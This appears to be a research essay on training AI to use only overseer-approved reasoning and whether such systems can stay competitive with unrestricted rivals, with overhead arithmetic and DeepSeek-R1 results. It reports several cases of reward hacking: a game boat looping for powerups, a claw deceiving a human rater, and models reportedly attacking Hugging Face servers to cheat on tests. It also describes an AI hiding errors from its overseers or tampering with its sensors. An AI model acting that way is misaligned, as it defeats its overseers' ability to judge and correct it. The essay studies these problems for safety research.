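# Training AI to reason in ways people approve of while keeping up with unrestricted AI

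## Why approved reasoning may lose to unrestricted AI

One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to train it to use only approved reasoning, meaning reasoning whose steps either match human demonstrations or are rated acceptable by an overseer. In most versions, the overseer is a group of people with AI assistants. Supporters hope that such a system would never reach a catastrophic decision, since getting there would take at least one step that no sensible overseer would accept.

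Other developers need not follow the same rule. They can build an unrestricted rival, an AI trained with whatever works best and with no limit on how it reasons. Some of what works best may be forbidden techniques, which are methods of training or reasoning that would improve performance but that the overseer disapproves of. Without them, the approved system would perform worse or need more resources. In 2017 Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online debates about AI risk, asked how such a system could remain competitive, meaning about as capable as the unrestricted rival for the same resources.

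### How AI systems learn to reason

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then refine it. One way to refine it is imitation learning, in which developers collect records of people doing a task and adjust the model until its output resembles theirs.

A perfect imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do, but Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose proposals Dai was questioning, explained in Arbital's *Against mimicry* why this guarantee of safety fails in practice. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. The robot then imitates the person best by failing every time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the human's, the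 standard statistical measure of the gap between them, is ln 20 (about 3) if the robot always fails, because the human fails in 5% of trials. The divergence is infinite if the robot ever succeeds slowly, because the human never does, even though slow success is what the developer wants from the robot.

Christiano's fallback was to have the system maximise a score, which is what reinforcement learning does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's preferences between outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from checking correctness, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right.

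Recent models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training them to do this has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. The same report includes a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly answered the coffee bean. But its reasons for rejecting the pencil and the candle were muddled. It wrote that they seemed to fit well because height and drowning did not matter much to them.

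An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so the coffee bean answer earns full marks. Step approval rates each step by how good it looks to the overseer before anyone knows its results, so the muddled step loses marks. A model that learns from outcome rewards can keep any habit of thought that tends to produce right answers, including habits no one would endorse or even recognise.

Unrestricted AI is also free to cheat through reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the training signal in a way the designers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects cases. A boat in a racing game circled to collect powerups and never finished the course. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently in order to cheat on tests.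 When cheating earns reward during training, the training strengthens it, so an overseer has good reason to be wary of rewards based only on outcomes. But human approval is also a training signal that systems can game. In another of Rogero's cases, a simulated claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab.

### An agent that acts on approval

In December 2014 Christiano described an "approval-directed agent", an AI named Arthur with an overseer named Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action whose consequences score best against some goal.

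The difference between goal-directed and approval-directed AI matters most when something goes wrong. A goal-directed AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from its owners, because they would correct it. If Hugh, the overseer of an approval-directed AI called Arthur, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur only acts halfheartedly, and Hugh can notice and improve. Hugh also doesn't have to settle every question in advance, because Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of when a new situation comes up.

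The ratings have to reflect the size of a loss. Christiano imagined Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives minus 1,000 to crossing when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating falls to about minus 9, and Arthur doesn't cross.

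Christiano acknowledged that because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a similar limit for an AI that must work in a human-like way. If either the person or the AI cannot learn a task, a system restricted to what both can do cannot learn it either.

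The 2026 essay *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* gives a more recent example (IDA is Christiano's later scheme for building such agents in stages). An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase made up to illustrate a plan the overseer cannot rate because they have no idea what it means. The number of plans is also a problem. A person considers several a second, and a useful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No team of people could supply that many, so the system has to rely on a learned prediction of the overseer's judgement, which can be wrong and which reproduces the overseer's ignorance as well as their good sense.

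Christiano also saw that an agent could choose its actions for approval while its internal reasoning still pursued goals. Arthur must think to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might choose each thought because it serves the goal of predicting well. He could then find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. Christiano's answer was to make the internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. Arthur would then have no reason to look for Hugh's errors, since Hugh would not approve of the search. This approach can't cover the lowest-level operations, such as moving a number between two registers in a processor, because they aren't decisions anyone could rate. But Christiano thought that heuristics the overseer would endorse could govern the lower levels.

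Extending approval from actions to all of the system's reasoning protects against an AI that exploits its overseer's mistakes, but a useful line of thought can then be rejected even when the action it recommends would have been approved. To go beyond the ability of one unaided person, Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer and the agent in parallel, with each AI helping to train its successor.

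### Dewey's argument from endorsed steps

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, discussed the idea in 2017 under the name "learning to reason from humans" while explaining his doubts about MIRI's research. MIRI wanted a complete, principled account of how an ideal agent should reason. Dewey gave that work about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, partly because he saw a roughly 75% chance that alternatives like learning to reason from humans were more promising.

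Dewey argued that if people can become confident that a system reasons in ways that match human demonstrations or meet human approval, they can also become confident in the system as a whole, because a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that humans endorse. The system would not look for perverse loopholes unless people endorse looking for them. It would also learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks, which help when nobody is sure what the correct theory of reasoning is. Dewey wanted it to recognise unfamiliar situations, act more cautiously in them and check in with people more often. He did not think it needed to imitate human judgement perfectly. Following Christiano, he argued that even a vague grasp of what people want is enough to rule out killing the user and to recommend asking the user what to do.

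The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a chain of sound steps is sound as a whole. Christiano held that approved steps add up to approved behaviour if the overseer is coherent, but real overseers make mistakes. If an overseer wrongly endorses one step in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a hundred-step argument has only about a 37% chance of getting through without a mistake. Most such mistakes would be harmless, and an overseer can go back and check, so this hardly refutes the argument. But it does suggest that showing each step is safe is not enough to show that a long chain is safe.

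Dewey listed three reservations of his own. First, an aligned AI far more powerful than a human might be much harder to build from learned rules of reasoning than from formally specified ones, and very little work existed on the question. Second, some of MIRI's topics might be necessary for reliability after all, such as how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that take too much computation to work out. Third, his arguments were loose, so there might be problems nobody had thought of.

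None of these is quite Dai's objection, although the first comes close. Dewey was asking whether people could build a powerful and aligned system this way at all, not whether it would keep up with an unrestricted one.

### Dai's question

In the comments on Dewey's post, Dai argued that the approach looked promising partly because few people had scrutinised it. The aim, as he understood it, was to learn from humans while keeping pace with unaligned AI. If the overseer rules out certain techniques because they might be dangerous, he asked, "how can we then ensure that the resulting AI is still competitive?" He later added that the rival to worry about "doesn't have an overseer or has an overseer who doesn't care about safety", and can use any opaque method. Copying that method without understanding it would mean copying its dangers too.

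Dai argued that anyone who calls the approach promising should give some details of how to solve the problem, and that the case for the approach becomes subtler once those details are included. He did not claim that the problem has no solution. The difficulty can be stated as five premises.

1. The system uses only approved reasoning. A developer denies this by approving results in place of reasoning, or by letting the system absorb skills that people have but cannot spell out as steps.
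2. The overseer disapproves of some techniques that would make the system stronger. Better tools for checking deny this, if they let the overseer approve a technique safely that once looked too risky.
3. No arrangement of approved steps delivers the same performance for about the same resources. Amplification, which lets an overseer work with many copies of an AI assistant, is an attempt to deny this. So is a measurement showing that the forbidden technique was worth little in the first place.
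4. A rival uses the forbidden techniques freely. Laws and agreements between developers would deny this if they held. So would a safe design good enough that the rest of the field adopts it, which Dai took to be one of MIRI's hopes.
5. The approved system has to be competitive with that rival. A developer denies this by arguing that a system can do its job while being somewhat weaker, or by holding enough of a lead to afford the cost of approval.

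If the first four claims are true, the approved system falls behind, and the fifth requires something the others rule out. A proposal that refutes none of the five does not answer Dai, even if its safety argument is attractive.

The third premise has gained prominent support since 2017. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that when people judge an AI's actions before seeing the consequences, they usually cap its performance, because the AI cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They thought it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expected systems to find more efficient ones through experience. They pointed out that an AI taught to reason by people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems by invoking spirits. Their best example is AlphaProof, a program that began with around a hundred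 thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

However, AlphaProof learned from a formal proof checker. Its success is strong evidence that unrestricted learning works well where a machine can verify the result exactly, but much weaker evidence about medicine or long-term strategy, which have no such checker. An overseer might also approve a strange proof that a checker has passed. But Silver and Sutton concede that leaving human modes of thought behind may make AI systems harder to interpret, which would lead a careful overseer to withhold approval. The second and third premises may well be true of the same techniques, for the same reason.

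The fourth and fifth premises concern competition, which does influence developers. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had pledged to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge concerned when to pause, not how a model reasons, so the episode doesn't show how much capability a developer would lose by requiring approved reasoning. But it does show a developer loosening a restriction on itself and giving its rivals as a reason. A commenter on the 2026 essay about approval-directed agents predicted that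 if an AI's makers limit its intelligence for safety, "someone will just copy your design and remove the limit."

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why a careful overseer and a careless rival part ways. Suppose an AI offers two plans. One is familiar and worth 70. The other is opaque: worth 90 if it is sound and minus 1,000 if it is not. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Let p be the overseer's probability that the opaque plan is sound. The overseer should accept it only if

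90p − 1,000(1 − p) > 70,

which simplifies to 1,090p > 1,070, so p must be above about 98.2%. At 98% the opaque plan has an expected value of 68.2 and still loses to the familiar one. Put another way, a success gains 20 over the familiar plan and a failure costs 1,070, so it takes more than 53 successes to pay for one failure.

An overseer who is 95% sure that the opaque plan will work is clearly right to refuse it, because its expected value is 35.5, about half that of the familiar plan. A careless rival that counts failure as zero compares 90p with 70 and accepts the opaque plan when p is above about 78%. A rival that bears only a tenth of the damage, with the rest falling on other people, accepts above about 89.5%. At 95% both rivals go ahead, and 19 times out of 20 they finish 20 points in front, so customers and investors will see theirs as the better systems. After fourteen such gambles,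 it is slightly more likely than not that at least one has failed, but the careful developer may have lost its market by then. If the failure harms everyone, the careful developer also suffers the damage.

In that version the rival's lead is luck, and over enough gambles caution wins on average. Dai's question is harder to answer when the lead comes from knowledge. Suppose the AI has good grounds, which the overseer cannot follow, for being 99.9% sure that the opaque plan is sound. At that probability, the plan has an expected value of about 88.9. The overseer is still only 95% sure and refuses it, which loses nearly 19 points of expected value on this one decision. An unrestricted rival with the same grounds gains those points every time it faces such a decision, with only a small risk each time.

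The overseer would do better to check whether the opaque plan is sound. With a perfect check, the overseer would score 90 in the 95% of cases where it is sound and fall back on the familiar plan's 70 in the rest, for an average of 89. A check is worth up to 19 points to an overseer who would otherwise settle for 70. If checking lowers the score by 5 points, the approved system averages 84 and closes most of the gap with its rival. If checking lowers it by 25, the overseer should stay with the familiar plan, even though the rival will pull ahead.

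## Deciding how competitive the approved system must be

In the worked example, a check that lowered performance by 5 points was worth having, but one that lowered it by 25 was not. A developer who wants to use approved reasoning in a real system needs to set a similar cut-off before running any tests. Otherwise, it is easy to decide afterward that whatever loss they find is acceptable.

Christiano proposed a strict cut-off in February 2017. He would count a method as a success if its overhead, meaning the resources used to make the system safe, grew more slowly than total resources, so that the overhead's share of the total tended to zero as AI systems became more powerful. He pointed out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since anyone can build a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much a developer has to give up. Ideally, a safe AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI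 anyone could build by any means, but Christiano accepted that safety would require some overhead.

### The arithmetic of overhead

Let R be the total resources that go into a system, in any convenient unit. If the overhead is R^0.8, its share of the total is R^0.8 divided by R, or R^−0.2. The table compares this share with a fixed share of 25%.

| Total resources | Overhead of R^0.8 | Its share of the total | Overhead at a constant 25% |
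|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 251 | 25% | 250 |
| 1 million | about 63,000 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 1 billion | about 16 million | 1.6% | 250 million |

The two methods have the same overhead at first. By the time the system uses a billion units, a developer whose overhead stays at 25% could free 250 million of them by abandoning safety, while a developer using the other method would free only 16 million and so be much less tempted to cheat.

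Approved reasoning does not meet this standard automatically. If an overseer spends one unit of effort checking every three units of reasoning, the overhead is 25% of the total however large the system grows. For the overhead to follow the R^0.8 curve, each unit of checking would have to cover about 15 units of reasoning when the total is a million units, and about 62 when it is a billion. So as the system grows, the overseer has to check more efficiently or check a smaller fraction of the reasoning.

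The overhead's share can also shrink too slowly to help. An overhead of R^0.95 passes Christiano's test, but it takes 71% of a thousand units, 50% of a million, and 35% of a billion. A developer therefore needs to know whether the share falls, how fast it falls, and what share is tolerable.

People disagree about how much overhead is tolerable. In a later debate, Christiano predicted that developers would put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. His opponent, who expected a race to the bottom, predicted 1% to 5%. Alignment investment is not quite the same as overhead, but the figures give a sense of scale. On the R^0.8 curve, overhead drops below 5% at about 3 million units and below 1% only at 10 billion.

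"Competitive" needs a numerical definition. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says one sign that AI has automated research is that it could replace all the company's researchers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. That is reasonable for comparing AI with human staff, but an approved system that needed five times as many resources as its rival would spend 80% of them on overhead, which falls far short of Christiano's standard.

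### What a ban costs

Christiano used his standard to judge methods that forbid an AI from using some technique. He argued that such a method clearly isn't competitive in general, because the forbidden technique will be the best tool for some tasks. But it is very hard to know how uncompetitive the method is. For example, a ban on searching ahead through possible moves would severely weaken a chess program but might make no difference to a translation program.

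By this standard, a system fails if any useful technique is forbidden and the developer can't find an approved substitute that works about as well. That makes Dai's question easier to answer, since nobody has to estimate the size of the loss. Christiano thought this was a good reason to prefer the strict standard. People guessing whether a moderate loss will turn out fine can easily be too optimistic, and a strict standard helps prevent that. He also thought that a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with those they can't.

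Another alignment researcher objected that Christiano's requirements seem very hard to meet and may not be necessary for a good outcome. If they are impossible, researchers may never find that out, and could spend years on them when a less demanding method would have been good enough. Christiano had already granted that the requirements might be impossible. In that case, he wanted researchers to understand clearly why, so they could prepare for a world without a fully satisfying solution.

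Both positions are reasonable because they suit different people. A researcher choosing what to work on can insist on the strict standard, but a developer who must decide this year whether to forbid a technique needs experiments to estimate how much less competitive the ban would make their system.

### A rival to measure against

An experiment needs a specific unrestricted AI to compare the approved system with. In March 2018 Christiano described one that he called an unaligned benchmark. It is a design for a powerful AI that he considered unsafe but that a safe AI would have to match. The design has three parts, which the developer trains at the same time.

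1. A world model learns to predict what the AI will observe after each action, by assigning as high a probability as possible to the sequences of actions and observations that actually occur.
2. A reward model learns from people. They look at sequences of actions and predicted observations and give each a score, and the reward model learns to predict the scores. The people see the sequences that look most promising to the system.
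3. A policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given point, improve through search. The system uses the world model to explore many possible futures and the reward model to score them. It then trains the policy to predict the best action that the search found, and the value function to predict the search's estimate. This is roughly how AlphaZero, the game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go.

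Christiano thought that very powerful networks trained this way could plausibly outcompete humans decisively, but that they would be dangerous. As the system improved, people would stop understanding why it chose individual actions and could judge only whether the predicted observations looked good. Making a camera show a good outcome is often easier than bringing one about, so a strong search would tend to find plans that tamper with the camera. The policy might also learn wrong goals that happened to earn good scores in training, then pursue them competently in new situations.

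To keep up with this benchmark, a safe system would have to satisfy three conditions that Christiano had set out a year earlier. It must not need extra engineering for each new subject. It must not need much more data or computation. The safety method must not force developers to use particular techniques or otherwise restrict their choices.

Approved reasoning has trouble meeting any of the three conditions. What counts as a good step differs between medicine and structural engineering, so the overseer needs expertise in each. Ratings of individual steps are additional data, and people are slow to supply them. Forbidding a technique violates the third condition by definition. Christiano hoped to meet the conditions through amplification, but he said it would have to work without significant overhead.

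The benchmark is now several years old. A developer setting a bar in 2026 would do better to compare its system with a reasoning model trained on outcome rewards, since a rival is likely to build one. The developer should also use a fixed set of tasks, give both systems the same resources, and write down the largest acceptable loss in performance.

### How to count the loss

How we measure a loss in competitiveness matters as much as how much loss we allow. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and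 the released version solved 81%.

The loss is 9.5 percentage points, or 10.5% of the tasks that the uncut version solved. A developer would therefore have kept a promise to lose no more than 10 points but broken a promise to lose no more than a tenth of those tasks. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The cuts also dropped the model below a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these numbers could justify calling the loss either acceptable or too large.

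Moonshot restricted the model's training data, not how it reasons, so these figures provide little evidence of how much capability a developer would lose by requiring approved reasoning. The loss was also in a skill that Moonshot wanted to weaken and that many customers won't miss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Determining whether the cuts harmed coding would require the uncut version's score on the same test. But Moonshot accepted a measurable loss while a competitor stayed ahead on Terminal-Bench, so developers will sometimes accept a loss in performance that their rivals avoid.

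Setting a threshold in advance doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell when a system has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but the results didn't show that the risks were high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

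Thresholds also give people a reason to misjudge whether they have been crossed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that crossing a threshold under the company's old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A developer who promised to use approved reasoning as long as the competitive disadvantage stayed below 10% would have the opposite temptation, to conclude that it was 11%. It would be better if someone with no stake in the answer measured it.

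### Spending a lead

Developers who can't meet Christiano's standard may still have good reasons to accept a lower one. In the 2017 discussion under Dewey's post, one commenter had a very strong intuition that large trade-offs between safety and performance would persist, and concluded that the only way to compete was to be ahead already.

A simple model shows how much a lead can pay for. Suppose that every developer's resources double every six months, and that extra resources can make up for whatever approval takes away. A developer who spends a share s on approval has 1 − s left for everything else, and so reaches any given level of capability later than a rival with the same total. The delay in months is

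6 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)).

A 25% share causes a delay of about two and a half months, and a 50% share causes a six-month delay. A constant share therefore fails Christiano's standard, but because the delay doesn't grow from year to year, a developer with a long enough lead can maintain that share indefinitely.

Some leads have been getting shorter. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a UK AI Security Institute comparison of open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills, two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In the simple model, a lead of six to ten months offsets an overhead of 50% to 69%, and a lead of four to seven months offsets 37% to 55%.

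That is still a lot of room, but the figures come from one subject and compare closed models with open ones. One closed developer's lead over the next may be much shorter. Open models are also improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test about three months after K3 appeared.

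A leader also has to be willing to use its lead this way. Anthropic has made a promise of this kind, which applies if it develops a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic says it will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. So the promise lapses if a rival catches up, even if the safety work isn't finished. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that the company may consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

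A developer that accepts the disadvantages of approved reasoning from the start will also find it harder to get ahead. Its lead has to come from something else, such as more computing power, better researchers, or earlier use of forbidden techniques that it has since given up.

### Winning only where it matters

Dai described a different way to reduce how competitive the system must be. As he understood MIRI's plan, its AI could gain a decisive advantage by being superior in a few especially important fields, without having to match every other design in every field. This assumes that a few fields will decide the outcome and that a safe system can be strong in those fields.

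Christiano replied that he would prefer to compete with unaligned AI than to count on one project becoming dominant, but that his approach did not strictly require this. He added that anyone comparing two approaches should judge both by the same goal. If MIRI's AI needs to win in only a few fields, it is unfair to demand that an AI that learns to reason from people win in all of them. This is a fair reply to the comparison with MIRI, but it does not show that approved reasoning would win in those few fields.

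AI safety research might not require a fully competitive system. *Introducing Superalignment* is a 2023 post about OpenAI's plan to build an AI that would do alignment research. In the discussion under it, one participant expected that closely supervising an AI's whole work process would make it somewhat less competitive. The participant thought a modest loss would not matter much for automated alignment research, which does not have to compete in a market. Such supervision might, however, take a lot more of people's time.

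The argument is weaker for research that makes AI more capable, because small advantages there compound. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a year of normal progress multiplies the effective resources behind AI by nine, through three times as much computation and three times better algorithms. If automation doubles the rate of progress, they grow 81-fold in a year instead. A developer who stayed at the normal rate because the overseer disapproved of the techniques needed for automation would be behind by a factor of nine after one year and 81 after two. Being safer and slightly better at alignment research would do little to make up for that gap, unless the research quickly produced methods that the faster developer was willing to adopt.

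### Making the transparent design the better one

Dai's other reading of MIRI's plan was that the rest of the field would adopt its approach out of self-interest. If researchers understood the principles of reasoning well enough, they might build AI whose workings people could follow and which also outperformed opaque designs. Dai saw no hope that approved reasoning would win over rivals in this way.

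The commenter who expected large trade-offs thought that both approaches could in principle draw the field away from opaque designs, but were very unlikely to succeed. MIRI seemed more confident that fundamental insights would make AI better. The commenter recalled an analogy with Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose cause-and-effect diagrams gave researchers a better way to reason about causes. Christiano seemed to hope only that making AI safe would reduce its performance very little. The commenter did not think MIRI had given good arguments for expecting the better outcome.

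The field has not moved in that direction since. Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, whose values were set by training rather than by human design. Silver and Sutton expect the move away from human ways of thinking to continue. A transparent design could still win on performance, but a developer can't plan on one today.

### Agreeing to accept the cost

If every developer accepted the same restrictions, approved systems would not need to match unrestricted ones. In 2017, Christiano expected such an agreement to be difficult. He argued that enforcing limits on AI is already hard within one country, and that a country that held back its own industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. Without an agreement, the most efficient systems would come from whoever would accept the greatest risk of catastrophe. He thought society would eventually make some sacrifice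 for safety, but that a larger sacrifice makes agreement harder to reach. Making approved systems more competitive therefore helps even if they never fully match unrestricted ones.

Anthropic made much the same argument in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

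The change was smaller than it first appears because, as Williams and Freund point out, the pledge had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy therefore started from strong safeguards that the company could weaken, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The change left existing protections in place.

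Cost was part of the reason. Anthropic had introduced its current protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost, but it doubted it could do this at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The cost of safety can therefore jump when a system becomes dangerous enough to need a new kind of protection, whereas a formula like R^0.8 rises smoothly. A developer who measures a small overhead today can't assume that the same curve will continue.

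Companies may still copy one another's safeguards without a formal agreement. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly reduces risk more than its own, if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model for this. Low-cost safeguards could spread this way, and a form of approved reasoning might too, though probably not if it is expensive. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

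Laws have more force than promises. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The rules make developers explain their safeguards, but they don't forbid particular ways of training a model to reason. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund reply that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for stronger rules.

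National laws would also leave out some competitors, since Anthropic is American and Moonshot is Chinese. By early December 2026, neither talks between the United States and China nor the G20 had produced a binding limit on how developers train AI. An agreement on approved reasoning would be unusually hard to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to detect a forbidden technique they would need to examine how a developer trained its models, which is among the things companies and governments most want to keep secret.

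## Measuring what a forbidden technique is worth

Before accepting a restriction, alone or under an agreement, a developer needs to estimate how much performance its system would lose, or how many extra resources it would need, if held to approved reasoning. Some forbidden techniques may add very little to a system's ability, while others may account for most of it.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know what it would lose by requiring a model to reason in readable English. It starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains two copies on the same questions with the same total computing power. The only difference is that one copy loses reward when its reasoning is hard to read. The total computing power has to include the overseer's checks, so if those use a quarter of it, the restricted copy learns with the other three quarters.

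Training settings that work well for the unrestricted copy may work badly for the restricted one, so the developer should put the same effort into tuning each. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and a gap of two or three points may disappear when the developer repeats them. The test questions should be new to both copies and hard enough that neither gets almost everything right. They should include some work that no program can mark, because a restriction that greatly reduces performance in mathematics may have no effect in business planning, or the other way round.

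A gap in points is easier to judge once the developer converts it into resources. If a system gains b points each time its computing grows tenfold, and approval leaves it g points behind, then it needs

10^(g/b)

times as much computing to catch up. With b = 10 and g = 3, the restricted system needs about twice as much, so half of its budget is overhead.

The developer should then repeat the comparison with models of several sizes, because a single size can't show whether the gap changes as models grow. If the gap stays at 3 points, the restricted system always needs twice the computing, which fails Christiano's standard because the overhead never shrinks as a share of the total. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the system needs only about 26% more. A widening gap would be the worst result, since the restriction would then reduce performance most in the most powerful systems.

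### What an overseer might forbid

The best-documented candidate is free-form reasoning shaped only by outcome reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.) The training algorithm then scored each attempt against the others:

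score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Training makes the words of a right attempt more likely and those of a wrong attempt less likely, within limits on how far one update can go.

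During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work without having been shown how. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Such training can also help in other subjects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites one study in which outcome-rewarded training on mathematics carried over to other fields better than imitation of worked examples did, and another in which the benefit was uneven and rarer tasks needed more data of their own.

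An overseer might also forbid reasoning in vectors, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally. A model that reasons this way writes no intermediate steps, so the overseer has nothing to rate. If AI agents sent each other vectors instead of written messages, those vectors would be just as hard to read.

Search can be unreadable because there is too much of it. A Go program may explore more than a thousand continuations before each move, which is too many for a person to read, even though they could follow any one of them.

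### What readable reasoning cost DeepSeek

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built another model, R1, from the same base model in four stages and tested it after each one.

1. To make Dev1, DeepSeek had the base model imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. To make Dev2, it trained Dev1 on reasoning questions with outcome rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
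3. To make Dev3, it added imitation of about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which involved reasoning.
4. To make R1, it combined outcome rewards with rewards that reflected human preferences.

The table gives the percentage of each test that the models got right.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
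| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1, the first version with readable, human-like reasoning, scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, 10 below on GPQA Diamond and 30 below on CNMO. These gaps are weak evidence that approved reasoning greatly reduces performance, because R1-Zero had gone through more than ten thousand rounds of training on reasoning questions with outcome rewards, and Dev1 had not yet had any. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of training examples.

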